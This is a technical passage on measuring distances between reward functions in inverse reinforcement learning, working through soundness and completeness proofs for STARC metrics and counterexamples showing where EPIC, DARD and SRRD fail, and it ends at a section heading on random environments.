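A sound distance can still be large between two nearly equivalent rewards. The crude distance of 0 or 1 is sound, but it puts A and A + 0.001B as far apart as A and −A, even though the worst-case regret between A and A + 0.001B is below 0.001. Anyone who used it to vet learned rewards would reject nearly perfect ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* therefore calls for a distance that is small if and only if it would be safe to optimize the learned reward. Showing that the distance is small whenever optimizing is safe requires a lower bound on regret.

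### Completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies satisfies J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

In addition, d(R₁, R₂) must be zero if both rewards tie all policies.

Soundness is a claim about every permitted pair of policies, while completeness needs only one bad pair, because one pair is enough to show that the worst case is at least that bad. The L2 distance is not complete, because A and A + 1000X are 1000 apart but have a regret of zero, so no positive L works. Completeness alone is as easy to achieve as soundness alone, since a distance that is zero for every pair of rewards is complete.

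The extra clause is needed when both rewards tie all policies. If R₁ ties all policies, both sides of the inequality are zero whatever d is. If R₂ does not tie them, swapping the two rewards caps their distance at 1/L, but if R₂ ties them too, swapping doesn't help. X and −X are each at most 1/L from A, so the triangle inequality would still allow them to be 2/L apart, whereas the clause sets their distance to zero.

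Skalse and Abate prove that any pseudometric d that is both sound and complete is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the rankings agree and the rewards are non-trivial, no move between policies that R₂ permits loses anything under R₁, so completeness forces d to be zero. A separate clause in the definition of completeness covers trivial rewards. Conversely, if d is zero, soundness rules out any loss under R₁, so every move that R₂ permits is also acceptable under R₁. A distance with both bounds must therefore be zero exactly when the rewards differ only by the three changes in the ordering theorem.

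### From distance to angle

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is complete. They convert the distance between the standardized forms of two rewards, R₁ and R₂, into an angle, then use the angle to find two policies that R₁ and R₂ rank differently. We assume for now that neither reward is trivial.

All non-trivial standardized rewards have length 1 under the norm n, so they lie on the surface of a convex solid around the origin. If n is the L2 norm, the surface is a sphere, and two points separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, which is at most θ. Other norms can have surfaces with flat faces and corners, where two points in similar directions can be further apart. Because the solid is convex, two points at angle θ are still at most 2(u/ℓ)θ apart under n, where u and ℓ are the longest and shortest L2 distances from the origin to the surface.

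The triangle inequality is enough to prove such a bound, although the published proof takes several pages of trigonometry. Rotating the first reward into the direction of the second, while keeping its L2 length, moves it by at most (u/ℓ)θ, measured with n. The rotation may change the reward's length under n, so it may then need rescaling. Rescaling moves the reward by exactly that change in length, which is at most the distance the rotation moved it. The two moves therefore total at most 2(u/ℓ)θ.

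Since the metric m in the last stage is at most a constant times n, the angle between two standardized rewards is at least some constant ℓ₁ times their STARC distance.

### The angle that policies can detect

A reward affects the ranking of policies only through its component in D, the space of directions in which occupancy measures differ. Standardized rewards need not lie in D; the zero-stay form of A, for example, does not. So we next project both rewards onto D and check that the angle between them does not vanish.

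Different outputs of c have different projections. Two outputs with the same projection would give every policy the same score up to a constant, so they would belong to the same class, and c has only one output per class. The projection is thus an invertible linear map from the image of c to D. Such a map multiplies any angle by at least the ratio of its smallest stretch to its largest. Skalse and colleagues prove this by reducing the problem to two dimensions, where the worst case is an angle centered on the direction that the map stretches most.

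For the zero-stay form in the two-state example, the stretches range from 0.316 to 0.707, so no angle can fall below 0.447 of its original size. The angle between A and B doubles, from 18 to 37 degrees. Starting from the zero-go form, it shrinks from 45 to 37 degrees. Both end at 37 degrees because projecting any canonical form of a reward onto D gives its minimal L2 form.

### A ball of policies

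An angle between two rewards leads to regret only if some pair of policies has occupancy measures that differ in a direction where the rewards disagree. The proof shows that such a pair exists by finding a ball inside the set of occupancy measures, with the same dimension as the smallest affine space containing that set.

Skalse and Abate use invariance of domain, the topological theorem behind the width argument for the upper bound, to show that the ball exists. A more concrete argument uses the fact that a vector is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies the flow equations with the starting probabilities added, splits each action's visits over next states in the right proportions, and has no negative entries. In the two-state example, the uniform policy makes 0.5 discounted visits to each of the four possible transitions. Adding a vector from D that is shorter than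 0.5 preserves the first two conditions and can't make an entry negative, so the result is the occupancy measure of another policy. The set of occupancy measures therefore contains a ball with a diameter of at least 1.

The same argument works in any finite environment whose states are all reachable. It starts from a policy that gives every action a positive probability. This policy visits every state-action pair, and its least-visited pairs limit the size of the ball around it.

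Let ε be the diameter of the largest ball. In the example, D has two dimensions, so the ball is a disc. The largest disc touches all four sides of the kite and has a diameter of 1.445. The policy that stays with probability 0.604 in either state is at its center.

If the projected rewards are at an acute angle θ, take two policies at opposite ends of the ball, in a direction that R₂ ties and in which R₁ rises as fast as possible. The loss under R₁ from moving to the worse policy is

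(length of the projected c(R₁)) · ε · sin θ.

The length of the projected reward and the range of J₁ are both norms on the image of c, so the length is at least a constant times the range. For acute angles, sin θ is at least 2/π times θ, which is at least a constant times d. Multiplying the constants gives L.

The published proof always picks two policies that have equal value under R₂, whatever the angle between R₁ and R₂. This step fails when the angle is obtuse. If R₂ = −R₁, for example, any two policies with equal value under R₂ also have equal value under R₁, so the chosen pair has no loss. The theorem is still true, because the definition only requires R₂ to rank π₂ at least as high as π₁. When the angle is obtuse, we can instead choose policies at opposite ends of the ball along the direction of R₁. R₂ then gives a higher value to the policy that R₁ ranks lower, and the loss is the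 full length of R₁ times ε.

In the remaining case, R₂ is trivial and R₁ is not, so R₂ permits every move and the regret is 1. The inequality then holds if L is small enough that L times the distance is at most 1.

### The bracket for the minimal L2 metric

For the standard metric of Skalse and Abate, the proof is much shorter. The minimal L2 form already lies in D, so there is no projection, and the distance is d = sin(θ/2).

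The range of J₁ is at most the length of c(R₁) times the diameter of the set of occupancy measures. Dividing the loss by the range cancels the length. For angles up to 90 degrees,

worst-case regret ≥ (ε / diameter) · sin θ,

and sin θ = 2 sin(θ/2) cos(θ/2), which is at least √2 · d. For larger angles the regret is at least ε / diameter, and d is at most 1. In both cases,

worst-case regret ≥ d · ε / diameter.

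In the example, ε / diameter is 1.445 / 2.236 = 0.646. With the upper constant of 2.49, this gives

0.646 · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 2.49 · d

for every pair of non-trivial rewards. A and B are 0.315 apart, so their regret must lie between 0.203 and 0.785. The true value is 0.667.

The lower bound is looser than the upper bound here, partly because its constant, 0.646, must hold even for opposite rewards, while A and B are only 37 degrees apart. Using sin θ instead raises the bound to 0.386. Also using A's actual range of 1.5, rather than the largest range possible for a reward of its length, raises it to 0.482. The remaining slack comes from using the width of the ball, 1.445, in place of the distance between two policies. The direction that separates A from B while leaving B's value unchanged runs exactly from go/go to stay/stay, and these policies are 2 apart. Using that distance raises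 the bound to 0.482 × 2 / 1.445 = 0.667.

When two rewards are very close together, their regret in this environment is always between about 1.7 and 2.24 times their distance, whichever direction the rewards point. This range is narrower than the bracket.

### Uniqueness up to constants

Two distances are bilipschitz equivalent if each is at most a constant times the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two sound and complete pseudometrics are equivalent in this sense.

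Suppose d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂. For a non-trivial R₁, the worst-case regret lies between them:

L₁ · d₁(R₁, R₂) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ · d₂(R₁, R₂).

So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the bound in the other direction. If R₁ is trivial but R₂ is not, the same argument works with R₁ and R₂ swapped, because both distances are symmetric. If both rewards are trivial, both distances are zero by the extra clause in the definition of completeness.

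All STARC metrics for one environment are therefore equivalent, and so is any future distance that satisfies both bounds. In the two-state example, the zero-stay distance (again half the L2 distance) and the minimal distance differ by at most a factor of √5 (about 2.24), the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch in the projection.

A factor of 2.24 can change which of two learned rewards looks better. The table compares A and B with the other pair from the upper bound, where the intended reward is 1 for staying in any state, and the learned reward is 1 for staying in state 1 and 2 for staying in state 2.

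| Intended and learned reward | Worst-case regret | Minimal distance | Zero-stay distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.667 | 0.315 | 0.160 |
| 1 for any stay; 1 or 2 for a stay | 0.375 | 0.209 | 0.383 |

The zero-stay distance ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. It is still a sound and complete STARC metric, and the misranking does not contradict the theorem. Equivalence up to constants does not determine which STARC metric orders pairs of rewards best. Skalse and colleagues found differences in practice when they compared several STARC metrics with measured regret.

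### Can anything improve on STARC metrics?

Skalse and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for an arbitrary STARC metric, because the constants depend on the environment and can be terrible. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics significantly, and that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards.

In the earlier environment, both actions leave the program where it is, and it starts in state 2 only 1% of the time. The set of occupancy measures is a rectangle 99 times as long as it is wide. For the minimal L2 metric, the constant is 0.0101 in the lower bound and 198 in the upper bound, so the two bounds differ by a factor of nearly 20,000. The upper bound needed its large constant, and a second pair of rewards shows why the lower bound needs a small one. Both rewards give 1 for choosing "stay" in state 1. In state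 2, the intended reward gives 1 for "stay" and the learned one gives 1 for "go". Although the metric is provably complete, it puts these rewards 0.71 apart, as far as rewards at right angles, when the worst-case regret is only 0.02.

A discount rate near 1 can have the same effect if the program passes through some states only briefly. Suppose it always starts in state 1 and either action moves it permanently to state 2. With γ = 0.99, it makes 1 discounted visit to state 1 and 99 to state 2, which gives a rectangle of the same shape and the same two constants. In the running example, where the program can keep returning to both states, a discount rate near 1 loosens the constants only a little, from 0.646 and 2.49 towards 0.52 and 2.83.

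But some STARC metrics avoid the problem entirely. Skalse and colleagues allow the range of J as the norm for the normalization step. Use it for the last step as well, and let d be half the range of s(R₁) − s(R₂). Then, in every environment that the theory covers,

d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 2d

whenever R₁ is non-trivial.

The upper half follows by the same argument as the regret of 2/3 for A and B. The loss under s(R₁) is at most the loss under s(R₁) − s(R₂), which is at most the range of s(R₁) − s(R₂), 2d. Since s(R₁) has a range of 1, the loss under s(R₁) is the normalized regret.

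The lower bound uses the k from the "best k" bounds. By linear programming duality, the worst-case regret is exactly the smallest range of s(R₁) − k·s(R₂) over k ≥ 0. Changing the minimizing k to 1 adds at most |k − 1| to the range, because a non-trivial s(R₂) has a range of 1. The difference |k − 1| is also at most the regret, because k·s(R₂) and s(R₁) have ranges k and 1, and the ranges of two rewards differ by at most the range of their difference. The range of s(R₁) − s(R₂) is therefore at most twice the regret, so d, which is half that range, is at most the regret. If R₂ is trivial, d is 1/2 and the regret is 1, so the bounds hold there too.

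For A and B this distance is 1/3 and the regret is 2/3, which equals the upper limit. The other pair in the table has a distance of 0.25 and a regret of 0.375, so the distance ranks the two pairs correctly by regret. In the environment with the rare state, the distance is 0.01 instead of 0.71, and the regret is 0.02.

No distance could do much better than a factor of 2. Distances are symmetric, but the regret for A and B is 2/3 in one direction and 1/2 in the other, so the two constants of any sound and complete distance must differ by a factor of at least 4/3 in this environment. The claim that STARC metrics are close to the best possible therefore holds for well-chosen members of the family.

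Computing the range of J requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward and for the difference between the standardized rewards. This is routine in a small environment, but there linear programming can also compute the regret itself. In a large environment, it takes several full training runs. Norms that take less computation avoid these runs but give worse constants.

### The assumptions behind the claim

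Skalse and colleagues note that their theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and they would like to extend them to continuous environments. This can go wrong for the minimal L2 metric, whose constants are 1/√N and 2√N when there are N equally likely starting states that the program can never leave. Both bounds therefore become uninformative as N grows. The constants for the range-based metric are 1 and 2 regardless of N, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the choice of norm.

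They also work with a single decision-maker in a Markov decision process, and single out environments with several agents as the most interesting extension. In those environments, an action's outcome depends on what the other agents do. If the other agents adapt to the program's policy, J may no longer be a linear function on one fixed set of occupancy measures, as every proof above requires.

The remaining limitation is their strong notion of regret, since a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics. The obvious candidate is the notion used in the EPIC bound, which is the regret between optimal policies. This regret is zero for A and B, so no STARC metric is complete for it.

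No pseudometric can bound this weaker regret from both sides. A can be changed gradually into −A along a path that avoids trivial rewards and on which the best policy switches only a few times. Between switches the regret is zero, so completeness makes the distance zero. Near a switch, the old and new best policies are almost tied, so the regret across it is arbitrarily small, and by completeness so is the distance. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to −A is then zero. But the best policy for −A is one of the worst under A, so the regret is 1 and soundness fails. A more permissive metric would have to give up one of the two bounds or use a criterion between comparing only the best policies and comparing all policies.

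## Why the EPIC and DARD canonicalizations fail the conditions

Two earlier distances also put rewards into a standard form before comparing them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) revised it into DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). Both standard forms are linear in the reward and remove potential shaping. Neither removes S'-redistribution, and DARD's standard form can also rank policies differently from the original reward.

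### EPIC uses the value function of an imaginary environment

EPIC needs one distribution over states and one over actions. Draw two states S and S' and an action U from them, all independently. The standard form is

c(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',U,S') − R(s,U,S') − γR(S,U,S')].

Raising the shaping potential Φ(s) by 1 lowers both R(s,a,s') and R(s,U,S') by 1. The formula subtracts R(s,U,S') from R(s,a,s'), so the two changes cancel. The term with R(s',U,S') cancels Φ(s') in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

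These extra terms are themselves a form of shaping. Imagine an environment where every action leads to a fresh random state, whatever the current state is. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s, E[R(s,U,S')], and let M be the average of m over states. After the first step, the future is worth the same from everywhere, so a policy that picks actions at random has the value function

V(s) = m(s) + γM/(1−γ).

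Shaping R with V adds γV(s') − V(s), which equals γm(s') − m(s) − γM, the three terms EPIC adds to R. EPIC's canonicalization is therefore value-adjusted levelling (VAL) with a value function from an imaginary environment and without the final averaging over next states.

This also explains why EPIC takes little computation. It can use a single average per state only because its value function ignores where actions lead. VAL requires evaluating a policy, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects to it because this can take about as much computation as learning one.

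In the two-state example with uniform distributions, the imaginary environment is the one with random next states, where VAL's invariance to S'-redistribution failed. The table gives EPIC's outputs in sixteenths.

| Transition | Possible? | Output for A | Output for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay, 1 | yes | −1 | −3 |
| 1, stay, 2 | no | 1 | 11 |
| 1, go, 1 | no | −1 | −3 |
| 1, go, 2 | yes | 1 | −5 |
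| 2, stay, 1 | no | −5 | 1 |
| 2, stay, 2 | yes | 13 | −1 |
| 2, go, 1 | yes | −5 | 1 |
| 2, go, 2 | no | −3 | −1 |

EPIC's map is linear, and its output is always in the class of R because it only applies shaping. Applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. But every policy has the same value under X, so a canonicalization function must map X to zero, and EPIC's map does not. It canonicalizes only with respect to potential shaping, like the divergence-free form in *Calculus on MDPs*.

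X also affects entries other than its own. Gleave and colleagues calculated that raising one entry of a reward by λ changes the shaping that EPIC applies by up to λ(1 + γp)qp', where p, q and p' are the probabilities of that transition's starting state, action and next state. Here that maximum is 5/16 of λ, as seen in the output of X for transitions from state 1. They recommend broad distributions over states and actions to reduce such errors.

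### Opposite rewards close together, equivalent rewards far apart

EPIC's distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over some distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that this equals half the L2 distance between the normalized forms, with transitions weighted by their probability. The proof requires the coverage distribution to draw s, a and s' independently from the same distributions as the canonicalization step. If these distributions are uniform, all eight entries count equally.

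The STARC column below uses the minimal form and half the L2 distance. The last column keeps EPIC's canonicalization but calculates the correlation only over the four possible transitions.

| Pair | Worst-case regret | STARC | EPIC | EPIC, possible transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + 10X and −A + 10X | 1 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.287 |
| A + 100X and −A + 100X | 1 | 1 | 0.0117 | 0.030 |
| A and A + 10X | 0 | 0 | 0.679 | 0.621 |
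| A and B | 0.667 | 0.315 | 0.471 | 0.357 |

A + 10X and −A + 10X rank all policies in opposite orders, but EPIC assigns them a much smaller distance than it assigns A and A + 10X, which rank all policies identically. As the multiple of X grows, the distance between the two opposed rewards shrinks towards zero, because both become mostly X.

The last column tests an obvious repair, which is to use a coverage distribution that differs from the one used for canonicalization, as Gleave and colleagues' definition allows. This changes the distances but doesn't fix the problem. X is zero on all four possible transitions, but its EPIC output is not, because the average reward for leaving state 1 includes the impossible transition. The repair would work in this example if the shaping used the value function of the real environment, and the distances for the first three pairs would then be 1, 1 and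 0.

### A regret bound that depends on the size of the reward

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret for EPIC. If π₁ is a best policy for R₁ and π₂ a best policy for R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · d(R₁, R₂) / (1−γ),

where ‖R₁‖₂ is the L2 norm of R₁. The constant K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies: K times the coverage probability of any transition must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. Uniform coverage satisfies this with K equal to the number of transitions, which is 8 here.

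Skalse and colleagues extended the result to every pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), and to every metric built from a potential-only canonicalization. For any such metric there is a constant U with

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R₁‖₂ · d(R₁, R₂).

The proof follows the soundness proof for STARC metrics until the last step, which replaces n(c(R₁)) with the range of J₁. That step fails here because the image of a potential-only canonicalization contains non-zero rewards with a range of zero, such as EPIC's output for X. However, n(c(R₁)) can still be replaced with the L2 norm of the original reward. In return, the constant U holds for all transition functions and starting distributions, whereas a STARC metric's constant applies to one environment.

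The bound is consistent with the bad distances in the table. A + 10X has an L2 norm of 10.05, and its distance from −A + 10X is 0.117. With 100X instead of 10X, the norm is about ten times as large and the distance is about a tenth as large. Their product is 1.17 either way, so the bound on the loss doesn't get tighter as the distance shrinks. The actual loss in both cases is 1.5, the whole range of scores.

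The constant in the original bound is also very loose. For A + 10X and −A + 10X with uniform coverage, the bound allows a loss of more than 100. When the intended reward is A itself, the bound falls below the range of 1.5 only if the EPIC distance is under 0.02.

### No potential-only metric is sound

Skalse and colleagues prove that no metric of this kind is sound, whatever the environment or norms. The proof generalizes the example with X. They take a non-trivial reward R in the image of c and its negative, and multiply both by a tiny ε, which changes neither reward's ranking of policies. They then add to each a positive multiple of the same trivial reward from the image, so that both have length 1. The regret is still 1, but the two rewards now consist almost entirely of that trivial reward, so the distance between them goes to zero as ε does.

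The published proof describes the added reward as pure S'-redistribution, but the images of EPIC and similar maps need not contain enough rewards of that kind. For example, EPIC's output for X is redistribution plus shaping, since it gives −3/16 for staying in state 1. The proof still works because it uses only the fact that the added reward is trivial.

Deleting impossible transitions doesn't restore soundness. When an action has several possible outcomes, S'-redistribution between them also produces trivial rewards. Potential shaping can't remove a trivial reward that applies to only one action, because shaping adds the same amount whichever action led from s to s'. A large multiple of such a reward can therefore hide the difference between another reward and its opposite, just as X does.

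### No potential-only metric is complete

A and A + 10X show that EPIC isn't complete in the two-state environment. These two rewards could rank policies differently in an environment where the program can make the transition that X rewards, so Skalse and colleagues construct another pair that ranks policies identically under all transition probabilities and starting distributions.

Let R₁ be 1 on (1, stay, 1), 0.1 on (1, stay, 2), and zero everywhere else, and let R₂ be the same with the values 1 and 0.1 swapped. For any transition probabilities, choosing to stay in state 1 earns between 0.1 and 1 on average under either reward, and no other choice earns anything. Each J is therefore a positive multiple of the expected discounted number of times the program chooses to stay in state 1, so both rewards give the same ranking of programs, even if the multiples differ.

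No shaping or scaling turns R₁ into R₂, so any metric based on a potential-only canonicalization assigns them a positive distance. With uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.738, which is larger than the EPIC distance between A and A + 10X.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues that only potential shaping is safe to add when the environment is unknown, because their theorem concerns additions that are safe for every reward. The difference R₂ − R₁ is safe to add to R₁ but not to the zero reward, where it penalizes staying in state 1 whenever this leads back to state 1.

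Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and they argued that no reward distance can give one in arbitrary environments. Their example is an environment where the next state is random whatever the program does. All policies then earn the same under B and −B, which depend only on the next state, so regret is always zero. They make this claim for every reward, which is too broad, since under A staying in state 2 still earns more than going. But their argument needs only B and −B, because a fixed distance that separates the two can't be a lower bound on regret there. STARC metrics avoid the problem by changing with the environment, and in this one they assign B and −B a distance of zero.

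R₁ and R₂ are a stronger objection to EPIC because their regret is zero in every environment. Even a distance that ignores transition probabilities could treat them as equivalent, but EPIC does not.

### The case for ignoring the environment

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for programs that will run in an environment nobody can test yet. It evaluates rewards even on transitions that are impossible during training, because these may become possible later. For example, if attempts to stay in state 1 sometimes led to state 2, A and A + 10X would no longer be equivalent. EPIC's distance of 0.679 would then have been a useful warning, while a STARC distance calculated for the old environment would be zero.

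Another of their arguments is weaker against STARC metrics. Suppose a user prefers three destinations in a certain order and the learned reward swaps the last two. The trained policy still goes to the first destination, so running it doesn't reveal the error unless that destination becomes unreachable. A STARC metric can detect the error in the original environment because it compares how the two rewards rank all policies.

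Skalse and colleagues reply that the dependence on τ isn't "a meaningful limitation", because one can use the transition function of the environment where the program will run, and VAL needs only samples from it. This is convincing when the new environment, or a good simulator of it, is available. Otherwise there is nothing to sample from, while EPIC's bound still applies. Even then, a small EPIC distance is weak reassurance, since A + 100X and −A + 100X are only 0.0117 apart but disagree completely in the environment that is available.

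### How DARD changes the formula

Wulfe and colleagues were concerned with learned rewards. EPIC averages over many impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward's values on these transitions are close to arbitrary.

To test this, they built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on feasible transitions and random noise on all others, much like A + 1000X. EPIC measured a distance of 0.642 between this reward and the true one in a simulation where the program has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and 0.529 in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Policies trained on the noisy reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward, with average returns of 12.2 against 9.6 in the bouncing balls simulation and 83.4 against 82.4 in Reacher. The coverage distribution contained only transitions that a random policy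 had actually made, so the noise must have entered the distance through the canonicalization, as in the last column of the table above.

In the first environment, a reward learned by regression had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on randomly paired states, including impossible pairs, the distance fell to 0.014, but the returns of the resulting policies barely changed (12.0 and 11.9).

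DARD replaces EPIC's random states with states that the program can reach:

c(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',U,S'') − R(s,U,S') − γR(S',U,S'')].

Here S' is a possible next state after s, and S'' is a possible next state after s'. Both come from the real transition function or a learned model of it. DARD assigned the noisy reward a distance of zero in both environments.

The first two terms in the expectation use only possible transitions. The last term can include impossible ones, because it pairs a state that follows s with a state that follows s', and there may be no way to get from the first to the second. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such transitions are much closer to realistic ones than those EPIC uses.

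### DARD's output can leave the class

The last term also depends on s and s' jointly, whereas a shaping term depends on them only through the difference between a function of s' and the same function of s. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the difference between DARD's output and R is generally not a potential shaping term, even though DARD gives the same output for R and any shaped version of R.

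DARD can change how a reward ranks policies, even in a small environment. Suppose the program starts at a fork, chooses a left or a right room, and stays there forever. The discount rate is 1/2, and U is uniform. Let N be the reward that is 1 for moving from the right room to the left room and 0 otherwise. That move is impossible, so all policies tie under N. But when DARD evaluates the move from the fork to the left room, S' is the right room half the time and S'' is always the left room, so the last term subtracts 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It subtracts nothing for the move to the right room, so the canonicalized reward favors going right.

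Skalse and colleagues said only that it was unclear whether R and its DARD form rank policies the same way. N shows that they may not.

They also prove that DARD isn't complete in every environment. In their counterexample, the program has two actions but visits three states in a fixed cycle whichever it takes, and the discount rate is 0.9. R₁ and R₂ are zero on all possible transitions, so every policy scores zero under both. On impossible transitions, R₁ is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and R₂ is the reverse.

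With uniform actions, DARD leaves the possible transitions at zero. It subtracts 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the impossible ones, so R₁ becomes 0.55 for the first action and −0.45 for the second, while R₂ becomes −0.45 for the first and 0.55 for the second. With uniform coverage of all 18 transitions, the two canonicalized rewards have a correlation of −0.993 and a DARD distance of 0.998, but completeness requires a distance of zero.

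Applying DARD's map again changes R₁'s entries from 0.55 and −0.45 to 0.505 and −0.495. So unlike EPIC's map, it isn't a projection.

The counterexample depends on the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues draw s and s' independently, so their distribution includes impossible transitions, but Wulfe and colleagues allow any joint distribution. If that distribution contains only possible transitions, both forms are zero on all of them and the correlation is undefined.

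### Does DARD bound regret?

Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues worried that some pairs of rewards might have a bounded DARD distance but unbounded regret, though they didn't show that a bound was impossible. They also left open whether two rewards can have the same DARD form without differing by potential shaping.

The second question has a short answer. Suppose DARD sends R to zero. Then R(s,a,s') can't depend on the action, because none of the terms that cancel it do. Writing r̄(s) for the average reward after s under random actions, we get

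R(s,s') = r̄(s) − γr̄(s') + γE[R(S',S'')].

The last term contains R again, so we can substitute the equation into itself. Each substitution multiplies the remaining term by γ, and it vanishes in the limit, leaving V(s) − γV(s'), where V is the value function of the random policy. This is potential shaping with the potential −V. Two rewards therefore have the same DARD form exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

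When the coverage distribution includes every transition, subtracting the DARD form's average, as a correlation does, and taking the length of the result gives a norm on the image of any potential-only canonicalization. DARD is then a potential-only metric with an unusual norm, so the results of Skalse and colleagues apply to it. It bounds regret relative to the L2 norm of the reward, but it is neither sound nor complete in any environment with at least two states and two actions.

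If coverage is limited to possible transitions, as in Wulfe and colleagues' experiments, neither kind of bound exists. In the environment with two rooms, let the reward W be 1 for going left from the fork, 2 for the impossible move from the right room to the left, and −2 for the impossible move back. DARD's output for W is zero on every possible transition, because the rewards for the impossible moves exactly cancel the reward for going left.

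Let Q be 1 for choosing the action "left" while in the left room, and compare Q + 10W with Q − 10W. DARD gives them the same output on all possible transitions, so their distance is zero. Under the first reward, the best policy goes left and scores 11, while going right scores 0, the worst possible. Under the second, going right is best, so optimizing it leads to a regret of 1 under the first.

EPIC can't fail in this way if its coverage includes every possible transition. Its output c(R) differs from R only by shaping, so it stays in the class of R. Therefore, if two outputs are perfectly correlated on the possible transitions, the original rewards must rank policies identically.

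### SRRD and sparse transitions

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) for cases where only a small share of transitions appears in the data. In a 10 × 10 grid, for example, a program that can only move to neighboring cells makes fewer than 400 different transitions, but there are at least 10,000 combinations of starting state, action and next state. Its standard form has eight terms:

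c(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',U,S₁) − R(s,U,S₂) − γR(S₃,U,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,U,S₅) − γR(S₂,U,S₆) + γR(S₃,U,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,U,S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s' and s, respectively, and S₅ and S₆ are the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. S₃ and S₄ are the starting states and next states of all the sampled transitions. The first three terms in the expectation combine ideas from EPIC and DARD, and the other four cancel the potentials that remain from those three.

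The map is linear as long as both rewards use the same sampled states. In the experiments on sparse transitions, each reward had its own sample, and the two samples could contain different transitions. This applies a different linear map to each reward, much like computing VAL with two different policies.

SRRD removes potential shaping, but its output stays in the shaping class only if S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, which the paper's proof assumes. Otherwise, the functions of s and s' that SRRD adds don't match, and part of the s' function is left over.

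The two-room environment shows the effect. Suppose the sample follows the program for two steps from the fork, and each state is weighted by how often it occurs. The fork then makes up half of S₃ and none of S₄. Under SRRD's form of N, going left scores 1/8 less than going right, although all policies tie under N itself.

SRRD also doesn't remove S'-redistribution, because its first term, R(s,a,s'), still depends on the particular next state. In the two-state example with uniform distributions, SRRD puts A and A + 10X at a distance of 0.572 over all eight transitions. The distance is zero over the four possible transitions, which is correct, but this depends on the environment being deterministic. When an action has several possible outcomes, moving reward between them can still change the SRRD form on transitions that do occur.

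SRRD's regret bound has the same form and restrictions as EPIC's, but its constant is 32 instead of 16 because the standard form has eight terms instead of four. The proof needs S₃ and S₄ to have the same distribution, and the starting states and next states in the coverage distribution to match. Long runs through an environment come close to satisfying both conditions, since almost every next state is also the start of another transition, but short or sparse samples may not. In the paper's ten-state illustration, S₃ lacks the two terminal states and S₄ lacks the starting state, so the bound's assumptions don't hold.

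## Estimating the distance and testing it against measured regret

In the two-state example, linear algebra gives V^π exactly, and a distance is a sum over eight transitions. A simulated robot with continuous positions and speeds has no list of transitions to sum over, so one has to estimate each part of a STARC distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues explain how to do this for value-adjusted levelling (VAL). They also compared distances with measured regret in small random environments, and compared estimated distances with known answers on a robot arm.

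### Estimating VAL from samples

The first task is to learn V^π, the value of each state under a fixed policy π, such as the uniform policy. The program follows π, and a neural network is trained to predict these values. After each step from s to s', an update moves the network's prediction for s slightly towards R(s,a,s') plus γ times its prediction for s'. These updates are called on-policy because all the actions come from the policy being evaluated.

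The next step is to average R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S') over next states sampled for the same state and action. One sample is enough in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, the average keeps some noise, which makes the estimated norm of the canonicalized reward too large. If a simulator can return to an earlier state, it can sample many next states from there to reduce the noise. Otherwise, a second network can learn Q^π(s,a) from single samples, since fitting a network to noisy targets averages them. Subtracting V^π(s) then gives the VAL output.

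The norms are the easiest part. A sum over n transitions is n times an average, and one can estimate an average from a random sample. Let v and w be the two canonicalized rewards, and let ‖v‖ be the p-th root of the average of |v|^p over transitions. The L_p distance after normalization is then

(average of |v/‖v‖ − w/‖w‖|^p)^(1/p).

The factors of n cancel, so the formula also makes sense in a continuous environment, where n would be infinite. If the normalization and the distance use different norms, a power of n is left over, but it is the same for every pair of rewards in an environment. Because the L∞ norm isn't an average, Skalse and colleagues estimate it by the largest value in the sample, which can't exceed the true value.

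For L2, one can instead subtract from each canonicalized reward its average over transitions, which leaves the reward in its class, and then apply EPIC's correlation formula. The result is half the L2 distance, with each transition weighted by how often it is sampled. For A and B under VAL with the uniform policy, the correlation over the four possible transitions is 0.832, which gives the same 0.290 as before.

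### Regret in 192 random environments

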